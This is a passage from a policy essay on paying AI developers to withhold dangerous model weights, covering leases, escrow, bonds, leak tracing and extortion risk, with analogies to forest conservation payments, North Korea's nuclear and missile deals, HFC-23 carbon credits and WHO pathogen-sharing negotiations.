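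If the harm, the price and the release value all fall by 20% a quarter as the model ages, the effect is the same as lowering the discount factor δ from 0.97 to 0.776, and the chance of a release at the $4 billion price falls to 24%. Ageing also widens the range of prices at which the payer buys immediately, because the developer would rather publish today than sell next quarter. The top of that range rises from $2.06 billion to $2.58 billion. The market for closed weights may therefore work somewhat better than the market for forests.

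The result depends on the buyer being free to avoid negotiating. Harstad points out that the two sides would otherwise agree at once. He also gives an example of what can happen when a buyer pays too little. Villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars, received little of it, and killed as many as 900 dolphins.

Harstad then compares buying a forest with leasing it, or paying the owner to conserve it for one period at a time. The lowest rent an owner would accept is (1 − δ) × C, or $60 million a quarter in the example, which matches the earlier condition without ageing. A sale ends the danger, but a short lease can lapse at any renewal. Leasing is better only if the forest would be expensive for the buyer to guard and conservation is worth little to the buyer compared with what the owner would gain by cutting. Harstad concludes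 that countries will buy conservation at home and lease it abroad.

Leasing suits weights because a foreign developer could keep a copy of any model it sold. The main drawback of leasing also matters less for weights, which need protection only until newer models overtake them. If the release value falls by 20% a quarter, it would be about $336 million after two years. The payer could sign one lease covering most of those two years, with weekly or quarterly payments, so that neither side has to renegotiate while the model is most dangerous.

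### Escrow, bonds and clawback

Under a lease, a new government might still stop paying. Escrow reduces that risk. The payer deposits the whole year's $1.32 billion with a neutral bank, so a later Congress can't cancel the rest of that year's payments. The bank pays the developer each quarter unless the developer has published the weights. But escrow does no more than a lease alone to stop the developer from publishing.

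A bond deters the developer from publishing because it deposits its own money and loses it if it publishes. A bond of $462 million would make it safe to pay for the first quarter in advance. But paying at the end of the quarter has the same effect and doesn't require the developer to raise money for a deposit. A bond is more useful when the payer has to deliver everything at the start, as with a shipment of chips. The bond would have to be about $1.44 billion to keep the weights closed for a full year after such a delivery. Z.ai, which raised about $4 billion in July, could just about afford that, but most smaller developers couldn't.

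A forfeited bond should go to a third party, such as a fund for repairing software, so that the payer can't profit from a false accusation. Chinese firms might refuse to leave a large deposit in a Western bank because Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

Clawback means that a recipient that breaks the agreement must return what it has received. This is a weak threat once Moonshot has spent the money, since an American court would struggle to collect repayment in Beijing. Clawback works best for money that a third party still holds.

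The payer can stop other benefits, such as rented chips, after a breach, but only the loss of future benefits deters one. If each payment only just meets the condition above, the developer is indifferent every quarter between staying and leaving. An extra $50 million a quarter for two years, worth about $360 million today, would give it a reason to stay.

### If the weights leak

An open release is an obvious breach, but blame is harder to assign when someone posts a model anonymously on a file-sharing site. In March 2023 somebody posted download links to Meta's first LLaMA model on the forum 4chan, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

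Identifying a leaked model should be fairly easy. Before the deal starts, the developer can give a neutral laboratory a random sample of the weights. If a leaked file has nearly the same weights in the same places, it is the same model, even if it has been slightly adapted. A leaker could rearrange the weights without changing how the model works, so the laboratory should also keep a record of the model's answers to secret questions.

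Tracing the copy is harder. The developer could give each company that hosts the model a version with tiny, harmless differences, so that a leaked file would show which company it came from. But anyone who obtained two versions could compare them and remove the differences.

Neither method can show whether the developer leaked the weights on purpose. Access records might, but the developer keeps them and could falsify them. Staging a leak would benefit a firm less than releasing the model openly, because the firm couldn't take credit for the model and many companies would be afraid to use a stolen one. An employee who believes that models should be open may be a more likely culprit. A thief, a foreign spy or a rival could also post the weights to wreck the deal.

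The contract can avoid part of this problem by treating payments and bonds differently. Payments should stop after any leak, whoever was responsible, because the payer is no longer getting anything for them. The risk of losing payments also gives the developer a reason to spend money on security. The developer should lose its bond only if arbitrators find that it leaked the weights or was careless with them. If the Chinese government signs the deal and its ministries keep copies of the weights, the government should accept responsibility for those copies too.

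### North Korea's reactors

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze the reactors and plants that could supply plutonium for bombs. In return, according to the non-profit NTI, North Korea was to receive two modern power reactors by 2003 and, until the first was finished, fuel oil rising to 500,000 tons a year. NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* reports that North Korea had to satisfy international inspectors about its past nuclear work before it could receive the reactors' key nuclear parts.

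The payers soon fell behind. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the US government had trouble finding the money for the oil each year, as its cost rose from about $30 million to over $100 million. By then the reactors looked unlikely to be ready until well after 2010. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2010) reports that from 1998 Congress also required the president to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before any money could be released. North Korea twice threatened to abandon the agreement.

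In autumn 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, and the oil deliveries stopped. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea announced in December that it would restart the frozen plants and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it said it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

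The payers abandoned the reactors that year, after spending $1.56 billion of a planned $4.6 billion. South Korea had paid $1.13 billion of the money spent. North Korea kept about $44.5 million worth of equipment. The United States had spent $403.7 million through the same organisation, mostly on oil.

Staging the payments worked in one respect, since North Korea never got the key reactor parts. The deal also kept the plutonium plants frozen for about eight years. But while inspectors watched those plants, North Korea worked on uranium elsewhere. A developer paid to withhold one model could similarly be training another. Stopping the oil shipments punished the breach but also removed North Korea's main reason to keep the freeze. Other governments then had almost four years to respond before its first nuclear test, whereas a developer could publish its weights the day payments stopped.

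### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní national park if other countries paid $3.6 billion, half the expected revenue, over 13 years. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013) sets out the terms. The United Nations Development Programme held the money in a trust fund, and anyone who gave at least $50,000 received a certificate entitling them to repayment from Ecuador if it ever drilled. If the fund hadn't received $100 million by the end of 2011, Ecuador could cancel the plan and return the money.

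By August 2013 donors had committed $52.2 million but deposited only $10.2 million, less than 0.3% of the target. Italy had promised $44 million and paid $3.9 million. Ecuador's fundraising team had spent about $7.3 million. PBS (2013) reported that Correa ended the plan that month, saying Ecuador had asked for shared responsibility and not charity.

The clawback protected the donors who had paid. UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* shows that by the end of 2014 the fund had returned $8.6 million of the $10.6 million paid in, and that none of the money had gone to projects. But hardly any potential donors had contributed. This outcome looks much like Harstad's model with many buyers, in which each buyer has little reason to pay while the oil stays in the ground.

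The certificates might not have stopped Ecuador from drilling even if donors had paid in full. They earned no interest, so Ecuador would have had to repay $3.6 billion to extract oil that UNDP valued at over $10 billion. A clawback from an AI developer would similarly have to exceed what the developer could gain by releasing the weights.

Ecuador began drilling for oil in Yasuní in 2016. Its voters chose to stop the drilling in a 2023 referendum, but only 10 of the 247 wells had closed by May 2026, according to the Waorani leader Juan Bay in Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuní oil drilling* (2026).

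### Norway's forests

Norway pays countries after they have protected their forests. It gave Brazil's Amazon Fund $1.2 billion between 2008 and 2018, according to Reuters' *Brazil must show Amazon protection is working, top donor Norway says* (2021). It suspended payments in 2019, when Jair Bolsonaro's government restructured the fund and deforestation was rising. Deforestation continued to rise, reaching 13,038 square kilometres in 2021, according to Argus Media's *Brazil's Amazon deforestation lowest since 2012* (2025).

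Norway resumed payments after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to power in 2023. The Brazilian government (2025) put forest loss for the year to July 2025 at 5,796 square kilometres, half the 2022 level. The Norwegian government announced a payment of 670 million kroner, or about $60 million, in 2024 (*Norway to provide NOK 670 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation*, 2024). Ranchers and farmers earn far more than that from cleared land, so the change of president probably mattered more than the money. Payments could resume because most of the forest was still standing, but once a model's weights are public, there is nothing comparable left to protect.

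Guyana's agreement is better evidence that payment can work. Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million over five years under REDD+, the name for schemes that pay countries to preserve forests. It would pay the full rate if annual forest loss was near or below 0.056%, less as the loss approached 0.1%, and nothing above that. In *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (2019), Anand Roopsind and colleagues compared Guyana's forest loss with a statistical model of the loss without the deal. They found that the programme had cut the loss by 35% while it ran.

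They also found that the loss more than doubled once the payments ended. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) reported that Guyana's forestry commission disputed this, using sharper satellite images and blaming drought for some of the dead trees. The economist Tim Laing wondered how the deal could have reduced the loss at all, since little of the money was spent in Guyana during those years. The rebound is therefore uncertain, but a developer could reverse course even more easily when its payments end, because it can publish all the weights it still holds. A sliding scale would also be hard to copy, because nobody can usefully publish 10% of a model. The nearest equivalent is to pay for each day the weights stay unreleased.

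Norway and Indonesia disagreed about what counted as a result. Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010, but several years passed before it paid for any forest protection, according to Devex's *Why Norway's $1B agreement to protect Indonesia's forest failed*. Indonesia restricted new logging and plantation permits. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, calculated that at the agreed $5 a tonne, the carbon saved was worth far more than the payment Norway proposed. Indonesia cancelled the agreement in 2021 and signed a new one a year later. RRI's *Indonesia–Norway Partnership Showcases Results-Based Climate Financing Model* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Indonesia had earned $216 million for verified emissions cuts. A deal over weights would need to settle in advance which models it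 covered and who would test them, because a model could lose most of its release value during a dispute half as long as the one between Norway and Indonesia.

Norway and Brazil are setting up a fund that would pay for forest conservation out of investment returns, so that it gradually stops needing money from aid budgets. Governments had announced more than $6.5 billion for it and hoped to reach $10 billion by the end of 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway joins Brazil in leading innovative rainforest fund*. An endowment could also let a payer avoid the yearly votes that delayed oil shipments to North Korea. But $10 billion invested at 5% would earn $500 million a year, which would cover little more than the first quarter of closure in the example with ageing.

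## Would paying invite extortion?

Paying in instalments protects a payer from a developer that takes the money and publishes the weights anyway. It doesn't remove the moral hazard of paying for closed weights, which leaves the payer unsure whether the developer would have published without the money, or whether it built the model in order to be paid.

### How payments could encourage threats

A developer that really plans to publish can exaggerate what it would lose by holding back. Z.ai might accept $126 million to keep a model closed for six months but ask for $460 million, citing lost fame and recruits that no outsider can measure. A payer that agreed would still get the six-month delay but would pay more than it needed to.

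A payer who buys off a false threat gets nothing. Alibaba, for example, kept Qwen3-Max closed to sell access. If a government started paying for closed weights, Alibaba could say it was considering publishing its next Max model and collect money for doing what it would have done anyway. False threats also hurt honest developers. Suppose a release would do $800 million of harm and the developer wants $460 million to withhold the weights. If the payer thinks there is an even chance that the developer is bluffing, the deal is worth at most $400 million to the payer. The payer therefore refuses, and a developer that wasn't bluffing publishes the weights.

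A developer could also train a dangerous model only because someone might pay to keep it closed. This is worse than a bluff, because it creates another set of weights that thieves could steal.

A developer that has been paid once could also ask for a larger payment when its next model is ready. If a government pays Moonshot $126 million, for example, Moonshot learns that the government expects at least that much harm from a release.

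Developers that already withhold their weights without payment may resent payments to others. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and would probably want the same money as Moonshot. It already has the models, so it could threaten to release one at no expense, though following through would reduce its hosted sales. It might release a weaker model to show that it was serious. OpenAI released a weaker model, GPT-OSS, for other reasons.

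### When a threat is worth building

A newcomer has a reason to build a threat if the payment it expects is more than the threat costs. Let P be the payment, a the chance of receiving it, K the cost of developing the model, and S what the model would earn with its weights closed. The newcomer gains by entering if

a × P > K − S

Kimi K3's training cost is hard to estimate. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many chips or computing hours it used, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Press reports put the cost of training an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million, but Moonshot's chief executive said the figure wasn't official and that much of the cost was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

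Company accounts support him. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research in the year to June 2025. Only about 12% of that, or $27 million, went on the final training runs of the models it released. At MiniMax, the final runs took about $32 million of $141 million. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A newcomer that learns from others what works could skip some of those experiments, so its costs might be well below Z.ai's total, but $27 million is probably too low an estimate.

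Z.ai's whole research budget for the first half of 2026, about $317 million, is a more current guide to what a near-frontier model costs an established developer. The table compares this budget with two of the earlier estimates of Z.ai's price. It also shows the effect of falling costs, using the 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports over the previous year's Kimi K2. The table assumes that the newcomer earns nothing else from the model and that its whole budget falls in line with computing costs, although salaries might not.

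| Cost of the model | Chance of payment needed if the payment is $126m | Chance needed if it is $460m |
|---|---|---|
| $317m | Not worth building | 69% |
| $127m, after one 2.5-fold gain | Not quite worth building | 28% |
| $51m, after a second | 40% | 11% |

Few companies would train a model at today's costs purely to be paid for withholding its weights. A company with other uses for the model would need a much smaller incentive. If the model would also earn $250 million from hosted access, its net cost is $67 million, and a 15% chance of receiving $460 million is enough to justify training it. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, best known for delivering food, has trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, by its own account entirely on Chinese chips. The model performed about as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. Meituan had its own reasons for building it, but payments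 could lead similar companies to train models too.

Falling costs would matter less if the best published weights kept improving, because a newcomer would have to beat them to threaten anyone. But if the payments work, those still publishing will stop, and the best published weights will stop improving. Beating them will then cost less every year, so a successful scheme makes it cheaper for newcomers to threaten a release.

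A fixed budget doesn't stop newcomers from building models to collect the payment. Suppose a fund has $1.84 billion for six months, enough to pay four developers the $460 million each wants for withholding its weights. If the fund gives an equal share to anyone with a qualifying model, and such a model costs $127 million to build, newcomers gain by joining until there are 14 claimants, who get about $131 million each. The original four would then get less than a third of their price, and would publish their weights.

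Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that if the United States banned strong open models, another country would eventually train and release them, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one on a large scale. If that is right, a payer can't assume that the number of holdouts will stay small.

### The plants that made more waste

The best evidence that payments can create the thing they are meant to remove comes from carbon markets. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, counted a tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and let factories earn tradable credits for destroying it. Under the Protocol's scheme for developing countries, destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon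 Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examines a parallel scheme that covered Russia. Companies at two sites there earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another powerful greenhouse gas, SF6. Schneider and Kollmuss compared the plants' monitoring reports with their past waste and the amounts their owners had originally projected.

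Two of the three projects began with safeguards meant to stop plants from making extra waste. In June 2011 they dropped those safeguards and recalculated their credits back to January 2010. Credits then sold for more than €10 each, far above the cost of destroying the gas. Production of both waste gases jumped to unprecedented levels in the same quarter and stayed high. The third project never had the safeguards, and its waste also rose well above past levels once it could earn credits. The plants increased their waste mostly by producing more of it per tonne of product, not by making more product. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that 28–33 million of the credits were excess, or 66–79% of those issued for periods without safeguards.

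The checks failed too. The projects' original documents said that the plants had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the scheme, but the revised ones said they hadn't. A different auditor confirmed each version. In some periods, the plants reported burning more of the gas than they had produced.

Regulators were already worried about the larger scheme for developing countries. Schneider had found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants there made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The EU banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market, and the scheme's managers revised their rules. The Russian projects removed their safeguards while this was in the news.

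According to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers couldn't prove fraud and could only point to the timing, and a Russian specialist rejected the finding. The timing is still strong evidence, because four plants making two different gases all increased their waste just when it became profitable. Carbon Pulse describes another study, of the developing-country scheme, which found that some projects received too many credits and others too few, so the errors may have cancelled out overall. But the study also found that some plants had increased production during the years that would set their allowance.

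The previous section suggested tying payment to how far a model outperforms the best published one. If the tests measure hacking, a developer could earn more by training the same model to be better at hacking, much as the plants earned more by making more waste from the same product. To discourage this, the payer could cap the payment at what it would give for models that existed before it made the offer. It could also avoid paying far above the reservation price. The plants made extra waste because each credit was worth many times what it cost them.

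### Payment for stopping missile exports

In June 1998 North Korea openly admitted exporting missiles and said that if the United States wanted the exports to stop, it should lift its embargo and compensate North Korea for the lost sales. North Korea later demanded $1 billion a year. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of weapons, cites a State Department estimate that North Korea had earned nearly $1 billion from missiles over the previous decade. The demand was therefore about ten times its average yearly sales, and an even larger multiple of its profits, since the missiles cost money to make.

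The United States and North Korea discussed the demand again in Kuala Lumpur in July 2000, while North Korea's reactors were still frozen under the Agreed Framework. The American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, refused to pay cash for "stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place", according to Washington File's *Einhorn Press Conference on N. Korea Missile Talks* (2000). But he offered to gradually normalize political and economic relations, with "tangible benefits", as North Korea dealt with American concerns. The United States had eased some sanctions the month before, and North Korea had reaffirmed a pause in long-range missile tests.

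North Korea's negotiator said the talks would continue only if the United States compensated his country for its "political and economic losses". Wagner's *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume* reported that a senior congressman introduced a bill the next day to restore the sanctions unless the president certified that North Korea had neither tested missiles nor spread missile technology. North Korea refused to stop developing missiles for its own defence but would still discuss exports if the price was high enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in Stalemate*.

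That summer Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, suggested another form of payment. AFP (2000) reported that he might accept American launches of two or three North Korean satellites a year, at a cost of around $900 million. Kim later said he had made a similar offer to Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, as a joke. The Arms Control Association reported that a seventh round of missile talks in November also ended without an agreement.

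North Korea's threat to keep exporting missiles was real, because it was already selling them to Iran and Syria, but its price was inflated. Refusing to pay avoided rewarding the demand but didn't stop the exports. Nobody knows whether North Korea would have settled for $100 million a year, or whether paying it would have encouraged others to start selling missiles. Einhorn's offer of normal relations was still an inducement, but it gave other governments less reason to copy the demand than cash would have, because few of them were under an American embargo.

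### Is it extortion?

Einhorn could refuse on principle to pay because his government thought missile exports were wrong. Open release of model weights is lawful, and many people welcome it, so a payer can't simply use the same argument.

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a neighbour who plans to put up a hideous building on his own land. If the neighbour really wants the building, paying him not to build it is an ordinary exchange. If he made the plan only so that you would pay him to drop it, your money buys only relief from a threat that wouldn't exist without the chance of payment. Nozick calls this second exchange unproductive, because you would be no worse off if the seller had nothing to do with you, and no worse off if everyone knew that such deals were impossible.

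By this test, Moonshot isn't extorting anyone if it accepts payment to withhold a model it was about to publish. If such deals were impossible, it would publish the model and the payer would be worse off. Alibaba's bluff does count as extortion, because the weights would stay closed even if deals were impossible. So does training a model only to be paid for hiding it, because the model wouldn't exist if deals were impossible.

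Nozick also limits the price. An author who discovers someone's embarrassing secret may charge for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as he would lose in royalties. The equivalent for a developer is its reservation price. Z.ai could fairly ask for $126 million if keeping its weights closed would cost it that much, but it couldn't fairly ask for $5 billion on the grounds that a release would do $10 billion of harm. Nozick allows a writer who delights in revealing secrets to charge differently. A founder who believes in open models could presumably also charge for acting against his beliefs, though that amount couldn't be audited.

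Wysocki (2024) disagrees in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, arguing that a libertarian should forbid such deals only if they are fraudulent. This rule would still forbid Alibaba's bluff, but it would allow a company to train a model in order to be paid for withholding it, as long as the company truthfully said it would otherwise publish. The rule may be sound as law, but the payer would still have to worry about how many companies tried to get paid this way.

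A proposal is usually considered a threat if it would leave someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer if it would leave them better off. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that the baseline can be what would normally happen or what morality requires. Moonshot normally publishes its weights, so measured against what would normally happen, proposing to stop for a fee is an offer. Measured against what morality requires, it depends on the model. If the weights would predictably help criminals shut down hospitals, Moonshot may have a duty to withhold them, and charging for that would be a threat. People who disagree about the harm will therefore also disagree about whether the fee is extortion.

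Blackmail is a harder case, because the act behind the threat can be lawful. Kiener's example is someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a medical trial. A developer that approached a government and demanded money not to release a dangerous model's weights would look rather like this blackmailer. But it would be strange to accuse a developer of extortion if it was publishing as usual and the government made the first offer.

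### Making threats less profitable

A payer could publish a general rule, such as a fixed sum for every developer whose unreleased model passes certain tests. Developers would gain nothing by bargaining harder or coming back for more, and those that had always kept their weights private would be paid the same as the rest. However, much of the money would go to those developers, and any developer that wanted more than the rule offered would still release its weights. A general rule also doesn't discourage newcomers, as the carbon credits showed.

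A cut-off date would discourage developers from threatening to publish weights in order to be paid. The payer could limit payments to developers that had published comparable weights before anyone expected a scheme. If the date were announced in advance, developers would hurry to publish weights to qualify. But a later developer would get nothing and might publish. The payer would then be tempted to make an exception, and newcomers would know this. A cut-off date would also pay developers that had published weights while excluding those that had shown restraint.

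Offering the reward to every state that promises to keep weights closed would remove that unfairness, and no state would need to make a threat to qualify. But it would be expensive. If 30 states each received $50 million a year and only three could train a frontier model, $1.35 billion of the $1.5 billion would go to states with nothing to withhold. Defensive software would be a better reward than cash because sharing it with one more member costs little.

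Audits can expose exaggeration and some bluffs. An auditor could compare a developer's claim with its accounts, its past releases and its internal plans from before the offer. Developers would have to show outsiders their trade secrets, and some would refuse. The payer should choose the auditor, and false claims need a penalty. If a developer inflates its claim by $300 million and audits catch a quarter of such claims, the fine would have to exceed $900 million and be deposited in advance to make lying unprofitable.

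The payer could also penalise release, for example by barring developers that publish dangerous weights from selling to its government. If that would cost Z.ai $100 million in sales, its price for keeping its weights closed would fall from $126 million to $26 million, and it would have less reason to build a threat. But China might retaliate against such a sanction, and the sanction wouldn't work on a developer with no sales to lose.

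With Chinese developers, the most promising protection against extortion may be to make fixed payments to their government that stop if any firm in the country publishes a covered model. The payments would then not rise if another firm like Meituan appeared, and Beijing would have a reason to restrain that firm. Beijing could still ask for more later, or exaggerate how much it must be paid, as North Korea did with its missiles.

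## What do the pathogen-sharing negotiations show?

North Korea got no money for its promise to stop exporting missiles, but Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses led to a lasting agreement. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose laboratories needed them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries were giving away the raw material for vaccines they couldn't afford.

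### From a refusal to a contract

The American government said that WHO's revised health regulations obliged every country to share samples without preconditions. Indonesia replied that viruses found on its territory belonged to it, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their biological resources. Fidler finds weaknesses in both arguments. The regulations took effect only in June 2007 and never expressly require countries to share samples, though he thinks a good-faith reading implies that duty. The biodiversity treaty was meant to reward countries for conserving useful plants and animals, so it fits poorly with bird flu, which Indonesia was not trying to conserve.

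A modest sum of money didn't settle the dispute. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help Indonesia and five other countries make and stockpile vaccines, but Indonesia kept withholding its samples. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, with the main disagreement unresolved. According to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, support for Indonesia from many developing countries forced WHO's members to negotiate a new system. They finished in May 2011, two years after the swine flu pandemic revived the argument over who would get vaccines.

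The result, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Countries are expected to send these quickly to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Companies that receive samples from the network sign a supply contract with WHO, which WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2024) describes as legally binding. The standard contract that WHO drew up in 2011 requires makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments:

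- Donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it.
- Reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices.
- Donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments.
- Reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices.
- License their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
- License it without charging royalties.

WHO can negotiate the 10% figures within a range of 5–20%. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, choose one commitment from a different list. Disputes that negotiation fails to settle go to binding arbitration.

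Companies that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* says that each company's share takes account of its type of business and its capacity. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) put total payments at $142 million by the end of 2017. They have since reached $350 million, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO has also signed more than 100 supply contracts, which cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

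The money has paid for better laboratories, surveillance and planning in 86 countries. Spreading it this widely limits the moral hazard, because Indonesia's refusal didn't earn it a special payment that might tempt other governments to refuse too. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the framework the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. The yearly payments have worked, but the vaccine contracts are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since companies began signing them.

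The framework also has a gap. Researchers can often design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence, which they can email. *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that the framework doesn't count sequence data as biological material, so a company that uses only the sequence may not have to sign a contract. In 2019 WHO's members closed part of the gap by requiring contracts for some indirect uses of the samples, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

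### The agreement that nobody can sign yet

After Covid-19, governments tried to extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, calls for a system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and sequences. In a pandemic, manufacturers in the system would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. If they made a billion doses of vaccine in the first few months, the target for WHO would be 200 million, of which at least 100 million would be free.

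The negotiators left the details, including who must sign what and when, to an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, has adopted that annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Poorer countries had good reason to want this order, because otherwise rich countries could have secured a duty to share pathogens and then argued about the vaccines for years.

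Governments missed their May 2026 deadline. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, reports that the assembly gave them another year and also asked them to draft binding contracts. In July, governments compared a model from the Africa Group with one from the EU. Both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and give each sample an identifier that stays attached to its sequence. The models differ on who controls the data.

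| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data stay | With the country or region that supplied them | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| How users get access | They accept a data agreement, and manufacturers also sign a benefit contract with WHO | By different routes for different users |
| Main argument for it | Suppliers know who is using their data and what they will get back | More laboratories and companies can join easily |
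| Main argument against it | It could slow research and encourage users to go elsewhere | Some users could be hard to trace and hold to their promises |

The EU's version also includes binding contracts, so the dispute is mostly about how much those contracts should settle in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would link access to pathogens with benefit-sharing from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full obligations on early research that might never lead to a product. Some want the annex to set only minimum requirements, with WHO negotiating the rest company by company. The EU's chief negotiator has criticised the demand for standard contracts as a "transactional approach" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia replied in September that it was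 not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

Lawyers have also criticized the hybrid model, arguing that it separates access from the duty to share benefits, and that anonymous access to sequences would make that duty hard to enforce (Muhoozi, 2026, *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model*). When November's talks opened, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

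Those talks ended on November 13 without an agreement. One of the chairs, Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes, said there had been considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The talks were the ninth round since July 2025. Governments plan three more rounds between January and March and hope to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027.

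### What an AI bargain could borrow

A promise of "access" or "support" would probably not satisfy a holdout that had followed these talks. China belongs to the Group for Equity, the 33 mostly developing countries for which Indonesia was speaking. If China took the same position on AI, it would want a payer to state in advance the number of chips to be delivered, or the amount and price of hosted access.

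Such a promise could usefully be written as a share of production, as in the vaccine contracts. Unlike the Diffusion Rule's fixed chip quotas, a share grows with the supplier. If OpenAI reserved 0.5% of its capacity for a country and then doubled its total capacity, the country's allocation would double too. A share would also protect the country when chips were scarce, as the vaccine set-asides are meant to do when doses are scarce.

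Governments can't deliver what private companies own unless the companies are bound too. WHO therefore contracts directly with manufacturers, which could let it reach companies whose governments stay out of the agreement. This matters because the United States has withdrawn from WHO, according to Global Health Matters' *Behind the scenes of the pandemic agreement*. In an AI deal, an American promise to give China hosted access would likewise require OpenAI or Anthropic to sign, and the Chinese government would have to be responsible for Moonshot and Z.ai.

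A contract with a company isn't enough either, because the company's government can block delivery. In 2021 India held back exports of Covid-19 vaccine during a severe wave of infections at home, though the international Covax programme was relying on an Indian manufacturer for much of its supply. The US government's order against Anthropic's models had a similar effect on foreign customers who had done nothing wrong. A deal over weights would therefore need a promise from the supplier's government not to block delivery, and a deposit that the recipient could claim if the government broke that promise.

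The party that must act first also bears most of the risk. Some rich countries want governments to report a dangerous pathogen within 24 hours of identifying it, while any vaccine would arrive months later. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a delegate from a developing country who refused to accept any duty to share while rich countries opposed contracts and early benefits. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but the refusal is consistent with their governments' public statements. A developer that withheld its weights would be in the same position, because it would start losing customers at once. It would therefore want the money in escrow before it agreed.

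The same delegate complained that some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a regional emergency, but offered products only in a full pandemic. An AI deal could easily repeat this mistake. If a developer must withhold a model as soon as it passes a hacking test, payment should start then too, rather than when a government declares the danger serious.

A supplier can also lose its bargaining power suddenly. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazil's laws on biological resources held up access to its Zika samples in 2016, but the talks became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could collect their own. Moonshot would similarly lose its bargaining power if Z.ai published an equally good model.

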